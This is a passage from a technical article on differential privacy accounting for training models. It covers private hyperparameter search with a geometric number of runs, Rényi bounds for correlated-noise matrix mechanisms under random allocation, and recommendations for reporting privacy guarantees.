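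Papernot and Steinke showed in 2021 that making the number of runs random solves the problem. If that number follows a geometric distribution with mean 100, the trainer stops after each run with probability 1/100. A poor final model then usually comes from a short search, so the probability of getting one rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0122, a factor of 1.23.

Google's *Add DP hyperparameter tuning and fix dependencies in Accounting* (2022) added the method to the Rényi accountant. For a geometric number of runs with mean m, the code computes

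R_search(α) = R(α) + ln(m)/(α − 1) + 2 · min over β of [(1 − 1/β) · R(β) + ln(m)/β],

where R is the RDP curve of one run and β is a second order, chosen separately from α. The last term is the same for every α.

For the running example with m = 100, the best β is 12, where R(12) is 0.390. The last term is then 2 · (0.357 + 0.384) = 1.48. The best α is 21, where the other two terms are 0.686 and 0.230. The three terms sum to 2.40, and the sharper conversion rule gives ε = 2.77 at δ = 10^-5.

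| Average number of runs | ε of the released model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.23 |

Going from one run to ten more than doubles ε, but the next tenfold increases add only about 0.5 each, because the added privacy loss depends on the logarithm of the number of runs. The trainer must release only the best result. The guarantee for one run must also cover the score used to compare models, so the trainer should compute it on public data or add noise to it.

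The formula uses Rényi bounds at two orders, and both can come from the totals the accountant already stores. Google's exact accountant doesn't support this kind of search. Someone who uses it for training can switch to the Rényi accountant for the search, though the bound for each run will be looser.

### Correlated noise

DP-SGD adds independent noise at every step, and this noise accumulates in the parameters. *Matrix mechanisms* correlate the noise across steps so that later steps cancel part of what earlier steps added. They release G + C⁻¹Z, where G holds the clipped gradient sums, with one row per step, Z holds independent Gaussian noise, and C is now a matrix, not the clipping norm. The noise in each step may be larger, but the total noise in the parameters can be much smaller.

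Without sampling, the exact formula of Balle and Wang applies directly. Multiplying the output by C gives CG + Z, which is a Gaussian release with independent noise and a sensitivity that depends on C.

Random batches make the accounting much harder. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (Schuchardt and Kalinin, 2026) studies a version of random allocation in which each record gets one of b slots at random and keeps it in every epoch. As with other forms of random allocation, the privacy loss doesn't split into a sum over steps. Feldman and Shenfeld's method avoids this problem only if each slot affects a separate coordinate of the output, as it does with independent noise. With correlated noise, a record's effect spreads over many steps, and the effects of different slots overlap.

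An exact calculation would have to integrate over an irregular region in as many dimensions as there are steps. An earlier accountant estimated the integral by simulation. Its guarantees hold only with high probability unless the mechanism sometimes returns no output. The number of simulations needed is inversely proportional to δ, so proving a guarantee at δ = 10^-8 takes 100,000 times as many as at 10^-3.

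The Rényi divergence needs no such region, because it averages a smooth function over all outputs. For a whole-number order α, Schuchardt and Kalinin expand the average into

R(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln[ b^(−α) · Σ exp( Σ G(r_j, r_l)/σ² ) ].

The outer sum runs over every way of choosing α slots r₁, …, r_α, with repeats allowed, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of them. G(i, j) measures the overlap between slots i and j as the dot product of the shifts that a record in each slot causes in the output.

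The simplest case is order 2 with independent noise and one epoch. Two randomly chosen slots overlap only if they coincide, which happens with probability 1/b, so the expression inside the logarithm is 1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/b. b steps of Poisson sampling with q = 1/b give the same value to leading order.

At order α = 20 with b = 100 slots, the sum has 10^40 terms. Schuchardt and Kalinin prove that no efficient method is likely to exist for a general matrix. If the matrix is *banded*, meaning that its nonzero entries lie within p places of the diagonal, each slot overlaps with only a few others, and a recursion over the slots takes about b · p · α^(2p) operations. For independent noise, p = 1, so this example takes roughly 40,000 operations. An earlier Rényi method for random allocation took time exponential in α.

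The running time grows very quickly with the width of the band, and p = 3 already takes about 19 billion operations. For wider matrices, the program leaves out overlaps outside a narrow band and adds ατ/(2σ²) to the bound, where τ is the largest overlap left out. The bound remains valid and increases only slightly if distant slots barely overlap.

The Rényi bound is still loose at small ε. For that range, Schuchardt and Kalinin offer a second method, which replaces the true pair of distributions with a more distinguishable pair that does split into steps, so a standard exact accountant can handle it. Users can compute both bounds and keep the smaller one.

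### How to report a guarantee

Privacy is usually reported as a single (ε, δ) pair, which is only one point on a curve. dp-accounting recommends giving the accountant a mechanism's actual parameters whenever possible, because one pair often doesn't capture the mechanism's whole privacy loss. Readers of a paper that reports only one pair likewise cannot accurately combine a model's guarantee with those of other releases, or compare it with that of a model at a different δ.

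Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting μ instead, because this one number describes the whole trade-off between the attacker's errors. For the running example, μ ≈ 0.25 fits closely.

Strictly, though, the smallest valid μ for the running example is 25. At extremely small false-alarm rates, the attacker's best evidence comes from the possibility that the record was in all 10,000 batches, so sampling no longer improves privacy. A μ of 0.25 is useful only if we exclude these rates or allow a small error. Google's exact accountant can estimate μ by excluding the smallest rates, and by default it checks rates down to 10^-12. Google recommends reporting the lowest rate checked and warns that the estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

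A single μ works less well when the noise is low. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 at δ = 1.1 × 10^-10 matches a Gaussian release with μ ≈ 0.33, but the central limit formula suggests that the run behaves more like μ ≈ 0.05 at ordinary error rates. Reporting 0.33 would overstate the typical leakage, while 0.05 would hide the rare cases that determine ε. Reporting the full curve of δ against ε avoids both errors, and an exact accountant computes it with almost no extra work.

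Whatever form the guarantee takes, readers also need to know the unit of privacy, the adjacency relation, the sampling scheme the code actually uses, and whether the reported guarantee includes hyperparameter tuning. Publishing q, σ and T adds one line and lets anyone recompute the guarantee with a better accountant. Sinha and colleagues give σ, T and the average batch size, but readers have to estimate q from the approximate number of tokens.
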